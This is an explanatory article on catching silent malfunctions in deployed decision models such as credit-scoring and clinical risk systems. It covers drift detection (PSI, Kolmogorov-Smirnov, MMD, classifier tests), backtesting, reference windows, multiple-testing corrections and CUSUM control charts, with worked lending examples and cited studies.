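# Drift detection and backtesting as ways to catch malfunction in deployed AI decision systems

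## What is a silent malfunction in a deployed decision system?

Banks, hospitals and insurers use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, which patient needs attention and which claim to examine first. Such a model learns from past cases and gives each new case a numerical score, usually an estimate of how probable some event is. A rule then turns the score into an action. The model and the rule together make up a decision system. A silent malfunction occurs when the system's decisions get worse but it keeps producing scores that look reasonable, with no error message.

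Operators have two main statistical ways to catch a silent malfunction. Drift detection looks for changes over time in the system's input data or output scores. Backtesting compares past predictions and decisions with what happened afterwards.

### From application to outcome

An invented lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. For each one, its software collects the inputs: income, existing debts, employment, and payment history from a credit bureau. The model turns them into a score, here the estimated probability that the applicant will default within 12 months. The rule approves applicants who score below a threshold of 10% and refuses the rest. In a normal month the lender approves 7,000 applications and refuses 3,000. The average score among the approved is 4%, so the lender expects 280 of them to default. A year later it can count how many did. Whether each borrower defaulted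 is the outcome (machine-learning writers call it the label), and the year of waiting is the outcome delay.

Every link in this chain can break:

- The data feed: the credit bureau starts to send monthly income where it used to send annual income, or a missing debt figure arrives as a zero.
- The software: a programmer swaps two columns, or a test version goes live.
- The model: someone loads an outdated copy, or the model learned a pattern that never held outside its training data, in which case the fault has been there since launch.
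- The threshold: the lender installs a new model whose scores run higher and leaves the cutoff at 10%.
- The world: borrowers start to behave differently.

None of this has to produce an error message. A program stops with an error when it meets something it cannot process, such as text in a number field or a server that does not answer. An income of 3,000 in place of 36,000 is still a valid number, so the model does the same arithmetic and returns a probability between 0 and 1. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the servers that run language models, makes a distinction that applies to most software. It separates loud failures, which produce crashes, timeouts or error codes, from silent ones, which return the code for success and pass every health check that looks only at status codes, response times and error rates. Monitoring catches loud failures and they get repaired, so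 records of past incidents contain too few silent ones. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write in *Failing Loudly* that one might hope for a warning when software meets unexpected inputs, but systems built on learned models "tend to fail silently".

Lending has a documented case. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, to pay $15 million. Most of the order concerned Equifax's handling of consumers' disputes, but CFPB's *Equifax Inc and Equifax Information Services LLC* also lists the sale of inaccurate credit scores after the company introduced "test code" on a live server that ran a scoring model. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*, lenders received wrong data for about three weeks in March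 and April 2022, and lenders and insurers overpriced some loans and policies as a result. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) puts the number of consumers with inaccurate scores in the hundreds of thousands. Lenders used these scores to set prices, so the scores must have looked real. For a lender downstream, the fault was in the data feed, and its own software worked correctly.

Problems at the decision threshold can be just as hard to detect. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. Its developers kept the threshold fixed and tracked the model over successive six-month periods. In the second period, precision (the share of flagged customers who left) fell sharply, while recall (the share of leavers whom the model flagged) hardly changed. The usual indicators of shifted inputs and missing values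 did not explain the drop.

Changes in the world are the most familiar cause. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) lists several for credit, fraud and health care: economic cycles, new regulation, demographic change and the effects of the model's own decisions on later data.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift means any change over time in the distribution of inputs, outputs or outcomes, harmful or not. To sort the kinds, write X for the inputs of a case and Y for its outcome, with Y = 1 for a default and Y = 0 otherwise. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

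P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the lender advertises at universities, and the share of applicants under 25 rises from 10% to 30%. A 23-year-old with a given income and debts is as likely to default as before, but more such people are applying. If the model learned enough about young borrowers, its scores remain correct. If its training data included few of them, its errors on young borrowers now affect three times as large a share of applicants.

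In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. A recession doubles the default rate among approved borrowers from 4% to 8%, but the people who default have the same mix of incomes and debts as earlier defaulters. The effect on the scores follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies everyone's odds of default by the same factor:

(0.08/0.92) ÷ (0.04/0.96) ≈ 2.09

An applicant with a score of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying these odds by 2.09 gives 0.232, which is a probability of 18.8%. So the lender keeps approving people it believes have a 10% risk, when their real risk is close to 19%. The ranking of applicants has not changed, because the same factor multiplies everyone's odds. But the model has lost calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

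A similar pattern appears in real credit data. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested three models on later loans. Their ranking did not get worse as measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), rose by 0.047 to 0.049. Any rise in the default rate towards one half would cause some of that increase, because it makes outcomes harder to predict, and the study does not treat the figure as proof that the relation between inputs and defaults had changed.

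Concept drift is a change in that relation, P(Y|X). Suppose rising interest rates strain borrowers with variable-rate mortgages. The default rate among applicants with a certain income and a mortgage rises from 5% to 9%, while tenants default as often as before. The applications can look exactly as they did last year, in which case the scores will too, but they will underestimate the risk for the applicants with mortgages.

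These types of shift can overlap. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), as the calculation shows, but only by multiplying the odds by the same factor for every X. A recession may change both who applies and who defaults. Researchers usually assume pure covariate shift or pure label shift because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, correcting for a shift requires some assumption about it.

### What the two methods compare

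Drift detection compares current data with a reference window, a stretch of past data that represents normal operation. The lender might compare this month's 10,000 applications with last year's. If p is the distribution in the reference window and q is the current one, the lender tests whether p(x) = q(x). Because the test does not use Y, the lender can run it on the day the applications come in and include the 3,000 people it refuses.

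Backtesting needs the outcome, Y. The lender takes the loans it approved a year ago, with the scores they had then, and counts the defaults. This measures what the lender cares about, but the result comes late and covers only the 7,000 approved applicants. Because the lender refused the others, it can't observe whether they would have defaulted. This is known as the selective labels problem.

Either comparison can raise a false alarm or miss a real malfunction. A false alarm is an alert when nothing that matters has changed. Some false alarms happen by chance. A test at the 5% significance level, run once a month on a system in which nothing changes, will raise an alert about once every 20 months. Others occur when a test correctly detects a harmless change, and if that change is large, a stricter significance level won't prevent the alert.

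Power is the probability that a test detects a fault of a given size. The lender expects 280 defaults among 7,000 loans, a rate of 4%. If defaults are independent, the count has a standard deviation of √(7,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 16.4, and setting the alert to go off above 307 defaults keeps the false alarm rate near 5%. If the true default rate has risen to 5%, the alert goes off with a probability of about 99%. If it has risen only to 4.4%, the probability is about one half. A lender with 700 loans and an equally strict alert rule would detect even the rise to 5% only about 40% of the time. The absence of an alert is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test's power.

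### Drift without malfunction, and the reverse

Drift is much quicker to measure than malfunction, but the two often don't occur together. Rabanser and colleagues write that distributions shift constantly in practice, that the change is often benign, and that nobody can directly compute the error on new data without outcomes. *CredWise* (2026), a study of a credit-risk system, measured drift with the population stability index (PSI), a common measure of how far a distribution has moved, where 0 means no change. For one input, the share of their revolving credit that borrowers had drawn, the PSI reached 0.33 in 2018. Yet the ranking of the inputs by their influence on the score was almost identical in 2017 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.996. The study concludes that PSI alone cannot prove that a model has degraded. Stable influence does not prove that a model still works, because it can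 keep weighing its inputs in the same way after those weights have stopped being right.

The mortgage example is the reverse case, a fault without any change in the inputs. A fault present at launch is another such case, because the reference window already includes it.

A measured fall in performance does not always mean that a model has decayed. In *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*, PR-AUC fell from 0.881 in the first month of testing to 0.777 over twelve months. PR-AUC averages precision over all possible thresholds, and a model that ranks at random gets a PR-AUC equal to the frequency of the event. Insurers had denied 44.8% of claims in the first month and 33.0% over the year, so the PR-AUC of random ranking fell by about as much as the model's. ROC-AUC (also called AUROC), which does not depend on that frequency, fell by only 0.035.

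### How common is decay?

An often-quoted answer is 91%. It comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They took four standard types of model (ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) and 32 datasets: 2 on the weather in Basel, 4 on patient delays in a hospital, 15 on flight delays at American airports and 11 on share prices. That makes 128 combinations. In thousands of simulated deployments they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date t₀, left it alone, and tested it dT days later. They recorded the relative error

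E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error, so that a value of 2 means the error has doubled. They report degradation in 91% of the combinations.

This finding has since been headlined *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* on the blog of Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, and *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* on Towards Data Science. The study supports neither headline as a statement about models in use. Its deployments were simulated, and the models were never retrained, though many operators would retrain theirs. The models forecast quantities such as tomorrow's temperature and did not approve or refuse anything. Twenty-six of the 32 datasets cover airports or shares, so they don't represent industry as a whole. The paper also gives no number for how far the error must rise to count as degradation, though in a separate analysis it treats a doubling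 as the limit of accuracy. However, the researchers left out datasets with abrupt changes, where one expects models to fail, and this probably made degradation look less common.

The study's 91% figure matters less than its finding that, on the same data and with the same training periods, a neural network performed well for a year and then deteriorated explosively while ridge regression stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone cannot explain why models fail or determine when an operator should retrain them.

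Newer studies follow systems in actual use. In the largest, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. They recalculated it for 7.2 million veterans, using 27.8 million observations. They found no significant change in performance between the 2016 and 2018 scores. By the 2020 scores, precision among the tenth of patients with the highest risk had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, and there were an estimated 18,288 more false positives. Much of this change again came from how often the outcomes occurred. Hospitalisations and deaths fell from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients, and the top tenth contained about 48% of them in both years. The score still picked out high-risk patients about as well as before, but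 a care manager working through the list would have found fewer people who were later hospitalised or died.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months, during which their models and thresholds did not change. The table gives AUROC and calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

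| System | Outcome delay | AUROC: validation, months 0–5, later | Calibration slope: validation, months 0–5, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration on the ward | 24–72 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D, risk from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

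All four systems got worse, and in A and B calibration deteriorated well before ranking did. Missing and late inputs tracked the loss of calibration much more closely than changes in the patient population did. This was a single-author study of four systems in one organisation, and it excluded any system that had been retrained, so it cannot give a general rate.

A model that isn't retrained doesn't always decay. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and ran it, without retraining, on data from the next six years. Its AUROC was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 afterwards. But the forecast of how many beds those patients would need got worse. Its average daily error rose from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly between 2020 and 2022.

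## How is a change in a system's inputs or outputs detected?

A drift test measures the difference between the reference window and a batch of current data as a single number, then compares that number with the values expected if both came from the same population. The comparison is needed because any two random samples from one population differ a little, and small samples differ more than large ones.

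### The population stability index

For this number, lenders mostly use the PSI. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace its name and its customary cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. To compute it, the lender divides the scores into B bands and works out the share of cases in each band j, in the reference window (p_j) and in the current batch (q_j):

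PSI = Σ (q_j − p_j) · ln(q_j / p_j)

Suppose the invented lender sorts its approved borrowers into five bands by score. In the reference window, each band held 20% of them. Now, from the lowest risk to the highest, the bands hold 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%.

| Band | Reference | Now | Difference | ln(now/reference) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
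| 2 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 5 (riskiest) | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total (PSI) | | | | | 0.135 |

If the average scores in the five bands are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%, the shift measured at 0.135 raises the average predicted default rate from 4% to 4.95%. On 7,000 loans, that means about 347 expected defaults instead of 280.

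Lewis's cut-offs put 0.135 in the middle category. Below 0.10 the lender need not act, between 0.10 and 0.25 it should investigate, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild the model. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that banks used these numbers without reference to their rates of false alarms and misses. To work out those rates, one needs the distribution of the PSI when nothing has changed. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, gives it as approximately

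PSI ~ (1/N + 1/M) · χ²(B−1)

for N cases in the reference window and M in the current batch. The chi-squared variable χ²(B−1) is the sum of B−1 squared standard normal variables. With five bands its average is 4, and it exceeds 9.488 only 5% of the time.

| Cases in each window | 1/N + 1/M | Average PSI without change | 5% threshold | Probability of 0.135 or more without change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
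| 100 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.190 | about 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0019 | practically zero |

The last column is the p-value. With 100 cases in each window, a PSI of 0.135 is unremarkable. With 10,000, chance can't explain it.

By the same formula, the customary cut-offs can be too low for small windows and too high for large ones. With five bands and 100 cases in each window, the PSI for an unchanged population exceeds 0.10 in 29% of comparisons and 0.25 in 1.4%. With ten bands, it exceeds 0.25 in 19% of comparisons. With five bands and 10,000 cases in each window, 0.10 is about fifty times the 5% threshold.

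Potgieter and colleagues checked this by simulation. They compared samples of 50 with a reference that they treated as exactly known, which gives the same factor of 0.02. Without any change, the PSI passed 0.25 in 2.3% of samples with five bands and 23.6% with ten, so the chi-squared formula is slightly optimistic for small samples. Then they shifted the population by a true PSI of 0.10. With five bands, 25% of samples of 50 passed the 0.25 cut-off, but only 0.01% of samples of 500 did. They count this as a failure to detect a moderate shift. It is strange for an alarm to become less likely to go off as the evidence of a real change gets stronger, even if a shift of 0.10 arguably should not pass a cut-off of 0.25 and the larger samples simply measure it better.

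The cut-offs are still published. Alibaba Cloud's product documentation page *population stability index* gives 0.1 and 0.25, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, lists 0.1 and 0.2.

Some fixed limit is defensible because a pure significance test on a large sample reacts to trivial changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* by du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) gives the example of a lender whose customers were 50% men in one sample of 100,000 and 50.5% men in the next. The p-value was 0.15%, although few practitioners would call this input unstable. A limit is better if it means something to the lender. Potgieter and colleagues test whether any band's share has moved by more than a tolerable amount δ, such as 5 percentage points, and adjust the threshold to the number of cases. If no share moves by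 more than δ, the average default rate can't move by more than δ times the sum of the bands' default rates. In the example above that sum is 20%, so a shift within 5 points changes the average by at most 1 point.

The PSI also has problems that changing the threshold can't solve. It becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the windows, and a nearly empty band can account for most of it. A category that grows from 0.01% of applicants to 2% adds 0.105 to the PSI. Ba recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite, when there are small categories. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that it is less sensitive to shifts, though this matters less if its threshold comes from its own null distribution. Tom (2022) points out in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability* that the PSI also ignores the order of the bands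 and depends on their number and boundaries. Moving 10% of borrowers from the safest band to the next one counts as much as moving them to the riskiest, and changes within a band don't count.

### Tests without bands

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares cumulative distributions. If F_p(z) is the share of reference cases with a value of at most z, and F_q(z) is the current share, the test uses the largest gap between them:

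D = max |F_p(z) − F_q(z)| over all z

In the lender's example, the cumulative shares at the band edges were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and are now 10%, 25%, 45% and 70%. The largest gap is 0.15. The 5% threshold is about 1.36 · √(1/N + 1/M), which is 0.19 for windows of 100 and 0.019 for windows of 10,000. The gap is therefore significant only with the larger windows, which matches the conclusion from the PSI.

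With enough data, the KS test can detect a change of any shape in a single ordered variable. It doesn't suit unordered categories, such as whether someone applied online, by phone or at a branch, but a chi-squared test on the counts works for those. The KS test is also weak when a change affects few cases. If a faulty feed turns 1% of debts into zeros, the true gap between the cumulative distributions is at most 0.01, which is below the threshold even with 10,000 cases.

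Testing one variable at a time misses changes in how variables go together. Suppose large debts used to belong to high earners and now belong to low earners, while the overall spread of incomes and of debts stays the same. Each column passes its KS test. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this change because it compares whole cases. It relies on a measure of similarity, the kernel, for which Rabanser and colleagues use

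κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two cases, and σ, which they set to the median distance, controls how fast similarity fades. Identical cases have a similarity of 1 and very different ones a similarity near 0. Then

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference window) + (average similarity within the current batch) − 2 · (average similarity between the two)

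If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. To get a p-value, the software pools all the cases, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original. The amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size, and two windows of 10,000 cases contain about 200 million pairs. The test's power to detect a change depends on the kernel and tends to fall as the number of variables grows.

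An analyst can also compare whole cases by training a classifier to tell old from new. The analyst labels the reference cases 0 and the current cases 1, trains the classifier on half of them, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 100 held-out cases, it has to get at least 59 right for the result to be significant at the 5% level, while with 10,000, an accuracy of 50.8% is enough.

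The method is weak in small samples because half the data go into training, and a simple classifier can miss complicated changes. But the classifier also ranks cases by how typical they are of the new data, so an analyst can examine the top-ranked cases to see what has changed. The analyst has to leave out columns that change by design, such as the application date, or the classifier will use them to separate old cases from new ones perfectly, even if nothing else has changed.

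### Choosing the reference window

The training data can serve as the reference because the model learned from them. However, a lender's training data contain only people it approved, so they will differ from a month's applications from the day of launch. Data from the first months after launch avoid this mismatch, but they include any fault present at launch and cover only some of the seasons. Comparing December with the previous December accounts for the season, but the comparison also reflects a year of other changes.

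Tests can detect a shift even between the training and test sets of a standard dataset. Rabanser and colleagues found one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits supposedly split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, a difference with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. By their own check, the shift did not reduce accuracy.

The size of the reference window also affects the false alarm rate. Potgieter and colleagues treat the reference shares as exact, partly because the old and new populations often overlap and so aren't independent samples. Ba calculates that with two windows of equal size and five bands, ignoring the sampling error in the reference raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 31.5%. If the reference is a year of applications and the batch is one month, the formula gives only 6.7%. The p-value of 0.15% in the example of the male customers was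 also calculated as if the older sample were exact. Including sampling error in both samples raises it to about 2.5%.

A rolling reference, such as the previous month, adapts to changes that the lender already knows about and accepts, but it also adapts to slow drift and so can miss it. Suppose the borrowers start evenly split across five bands and shift over 20 months, in equal steps, to 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Apart from sampling noise, each month's PSI against the month before is only 0.0003 to 0.0004. With 10,000 cases a month, the test raises an alert about 15% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were changing. The lender would get about three scattered alerts in 20 months and could easily dismiss them as chance. Against a fixed reference, the PSI grows roughly with the square of the elapsed time, and an alert is almost certain by the fourth month.

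Comparing against a fixed reference, by contrast, will raise an alert every month after the lender starts advertising at universities, until someone resets the reference. Running both comparisons takes little extra work, but if the lender can run only one, the fixed reference is better for catching gradual decay.

### Missing values and many columns

Simple checks should come before any of these tests. A schema specifies each column's type, unit, and permitted range and categories, and the software counts violations. The switch from annual to monthly income passes a range check, but a check on the median catches it because the median drops to a twelfth of its old value.

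Counting missing values is just as easy and can detect small changes. If the share of applications without a debt figure rises from 2% to 3%, with 10,000 applications in each window, the difference is 4.5 standard errors. The count has to be done before the software fills the gaps with zeros or averages, because afterwards the column looks complete. Missing values are worth tracking because calibration in Kopanitsa's clinical systems got worse as inputs went missing or arrived late.

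If a lender tests 50 independent input columns every month at the 5% level, at least one test raises a false alarm in 92% of the months in which nothing changes. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a column is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.001. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5% no matter how the columns depend on each other, and Rabanser and colleagues chose it for that reason. The correction also makes real shifts harder to detect, especially in small samples. With five bands and windows of 100, the PSI threshold rises from 0.19 to 0.37, so only large shifts can pass it. With windows of 10,000, it rises from 0.0019 to 0.0037, which is still low enough to detect small shifts.

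Ba uses the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is at most i · α/K (where α is the significance level), and flags every column up to that rank. Suppose α is 0.05, the five smallest of 50 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0015, 0.0028, 0.0039 and 0.012, and the rest exceed 0.05. The limits for the first five ranks are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005, so the procedure flags four columns, while Bonferroni would flag one. In exchange for flagging more columns, the operator accepts some false alarms, but the procedure limits their expected share of the flagged columns if the tests are independent or positively related. Repeating the tests every month also multiplies false alarms and requires separate methods.

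Corrections of this kind work poorly for images. An X-ray can have millions of pixels, each of which means little alone, and the Bonferroni limit for a million tests is 0.00000005. Analysts therefore reduce each image to a short list of numbers before testing. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues did this in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), using chest X-rays from two NHS trusts in Britain. They used RAD-DINO, a Microsoft model, to convert each X-ray into a list of features, then shortened the list with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of features that vary most. They measured how far each X-ray was from the average and monitored the diagnostic AI's outputs separately.

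There were few outliers, and most had image-quality problems that staff could fix. But the threshold was set a little above the 90th percentile of the X-rays' own distances, so some X-rays in any collection would count as outliers. The input results also cover only one of the two sites, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and the researchers extracted the other site's data too late.

### How well do the tests work?

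In *Failing Loudly*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019, Rabanser and colleagues compared many combinations of dimensionality reduction and statistical test on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered the test set by adding noise to images, rotating, moving and zooming them, making adversarial changes (small alterations designed to fool a model), or removing images of one class. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. They then gave each method between 10 and 10,000 test images and recorded how often it detected the shift at the 5% significance level.

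| What the test compared | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output probabilities | KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | KS | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Features from an untrained neural network | MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Old and new images | classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Tests on the model's own outputs did best in all three columns. Earlier work by Lipton, Wang and Smola gave a theoretical reason to expect this for label shift. They had shown that under label shift the inputs change if and only if the model's outputs change, as long as the model's confusion matrix (the table of how often it mistakes one class for another) is invertible. Rabanser and colleagues found that the outputs also worked well for other kinds of shift.

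This is probably because a trained model has already condensed each image into the features that matter for its task. Testing the outputs also involves fewer tests, so the Bonferroni correction is less strict. MNIST images have 784 pixels and the model has ten outputs, so the significance threshold is 0.00006 for each pixel and 0.005 for each output. Testing the full probabilities worked much better than testing the predicted class alone, which detected only 22% of shifts with 100 images. A drop in confidence from 95% to 60% changes the probabilities but may leave the predicted class the same.

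The tests often missed small shifts. Even with 10,000 images, the tests on outputs detected slight noise only 10% of the time and the removal of images from one class 70% of the time. With 100 images, they detected 64% of the shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one in ten.

These results may not apply to a lender, whose model has a single output. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that one input can move towards lower risk while another moves towards higher risk, leaving the average score unchanged. The lender would have to test its inputs as well to notice these shifts.

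*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026), a later comparison, used tabular data and ranked the methods differently. It simulated 30 days of monitoring on a census dataset with 14 columns, in daily batches of 50 to 500 people. With ten bands and a cut-off of 0.2, the PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on almost none with batches of 250 or more. False alarms are expected in small batches because, under the null distribution, the average PSI of an unchanged column with ten bands and 50 cases is already about 9/50 = 0.18.

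Singh then shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years. The KS test detected the shift on up to 90% of days and the old-versus-new classifier on up to 46%, but MMD with its default kernel detected almost nothing. This is probably because MMD calculates a single distance over all 14 columns, so a shift in one column changes it very little. Singh's findings on the Bonferroni correction are less reliable. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list the same number with and without it. The corrected significance level, 0.007, is also 0.05 divided by 7, although the data has 14 columns.

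### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Some changes in a system's outputs are large enough to see without these methods. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts before and after each hospital's first case of COVID-19. They used the same alert threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

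| Week starting, relative to the first case | Patients per day | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| 1 week before | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

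Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert had stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% for more than two months, but it was outside that range one week after the first case. The number of alerts was still normal at that point because the hospitals had fewer patients, so a monitor that counted only alerts would have detected the change a week later. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient.

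Part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence could have raised the share only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients who were getting higher scores. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct warnings about very sick people or false alarms caused by COVID-19 rather than sepsis.

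## How can a system be watched continuously without constant false alarms?

A lender that runs one independent drift test a day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, because 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79. Over a year it should expect about 18 false alarms. A Bonferroni correction for 30 tests brings the 30-day chance back to 5%, but testing on the 31st day requires a new correction. Methods designed for continuous monitoring control how often false alarms occur over time, and most also carry evidence over from day to day.

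### Run length and delay

The average run length is the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average number of observations between a change and the alarm. For independent daily tests, each is 1 divided by the daily probability of an alarm, calculated without the change for the run length and with it for the delay. The table shows both for a lender that raises an alarm when a normally distributed daily figure is too high.

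| Threshold, in standard deviations above normal | Average run length without change | Delay after a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.645 (the 5% level) | 20 days | 3.9 days |
| 2 | 44 days | 6.3 days |
| 3 | 741 days | 44 days |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 makes false alarms 17 times rarer and detection seven times slower. No threshold avoids this trade-off, but a method that combines several days of data can detect problems sooner without raising more false alarms.

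### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to monitor production. Suppose the invented lender tracks the average score of the loans it approves each day. This average is normally 4.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. On a Shewhart chart, the lender marks limits three standard deviations either side of normal, at 3.4% and 4.6%, and investigates any day outside them. If nothing changes, a false alarm occurs about once every 370 days on average, but the first 30 days still carry an 8% chance of one.

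The Shewhart chart uses each day's figure alone, so it is slow to detect small shifts. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds the deviations up:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k)

Here x_t is today's figure, μ₀ is the normal level and S₀ = 0. The allowance k makes the sum tend downwards while nothing is wrong. The maximum stops the sum from falling below zero, so a long good period can't offset a later fault. The lender raises an alarm when S_t passes a limit h. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect. For a shift of exactly that size, this gives the shortest delay of any chart with the same run length.

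The lender sets k to 0.1 to detect a rise of one standard deviation, and sets the limit h to 1.0, which is five standard deviations. In this example, the true average rises to 4.3% on day 5.

| Day | Average score x_t (%) | x_t − 4.0 − 0.1 | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3.9 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
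| 7 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 (alarm) |

No day is outside the Shewhart limits, but the CUSUM passes 1.0 on day 9. The sum was last at zero on day 4, which suggests that the change began on day 5. The estimated new level is 4.0 + 0.1 + 1.1/5 = 4.32%.

A second sum with the signs reversed detects decreases. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives run lengths for this two-sided CUSUM with the same settings, and for the Shewhart chart.

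| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370.40 | 465.44 |
| 0.5 | 155.22 | 38.00 |
| 1 | 43.89 | 10.38 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.57 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation four times faster than the Shewhart chart and has fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so quality engineers often run both. After a repair, they can start the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero in case the repair didn't work. This cuts the delay for a shift of one standard deviation to 6.35, while the run length when there is no shift falls only to 430.

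These figures hold only if the normal level is known exactly. If the lender's estimate of it is wrong by half a standard deviation, the error affects the chart as a real shift would, and the average time to a false alarm drops from 465 days to 38. A week of reference data is too little, because the standard error of a seven-day average is 0.38 standard deviations.

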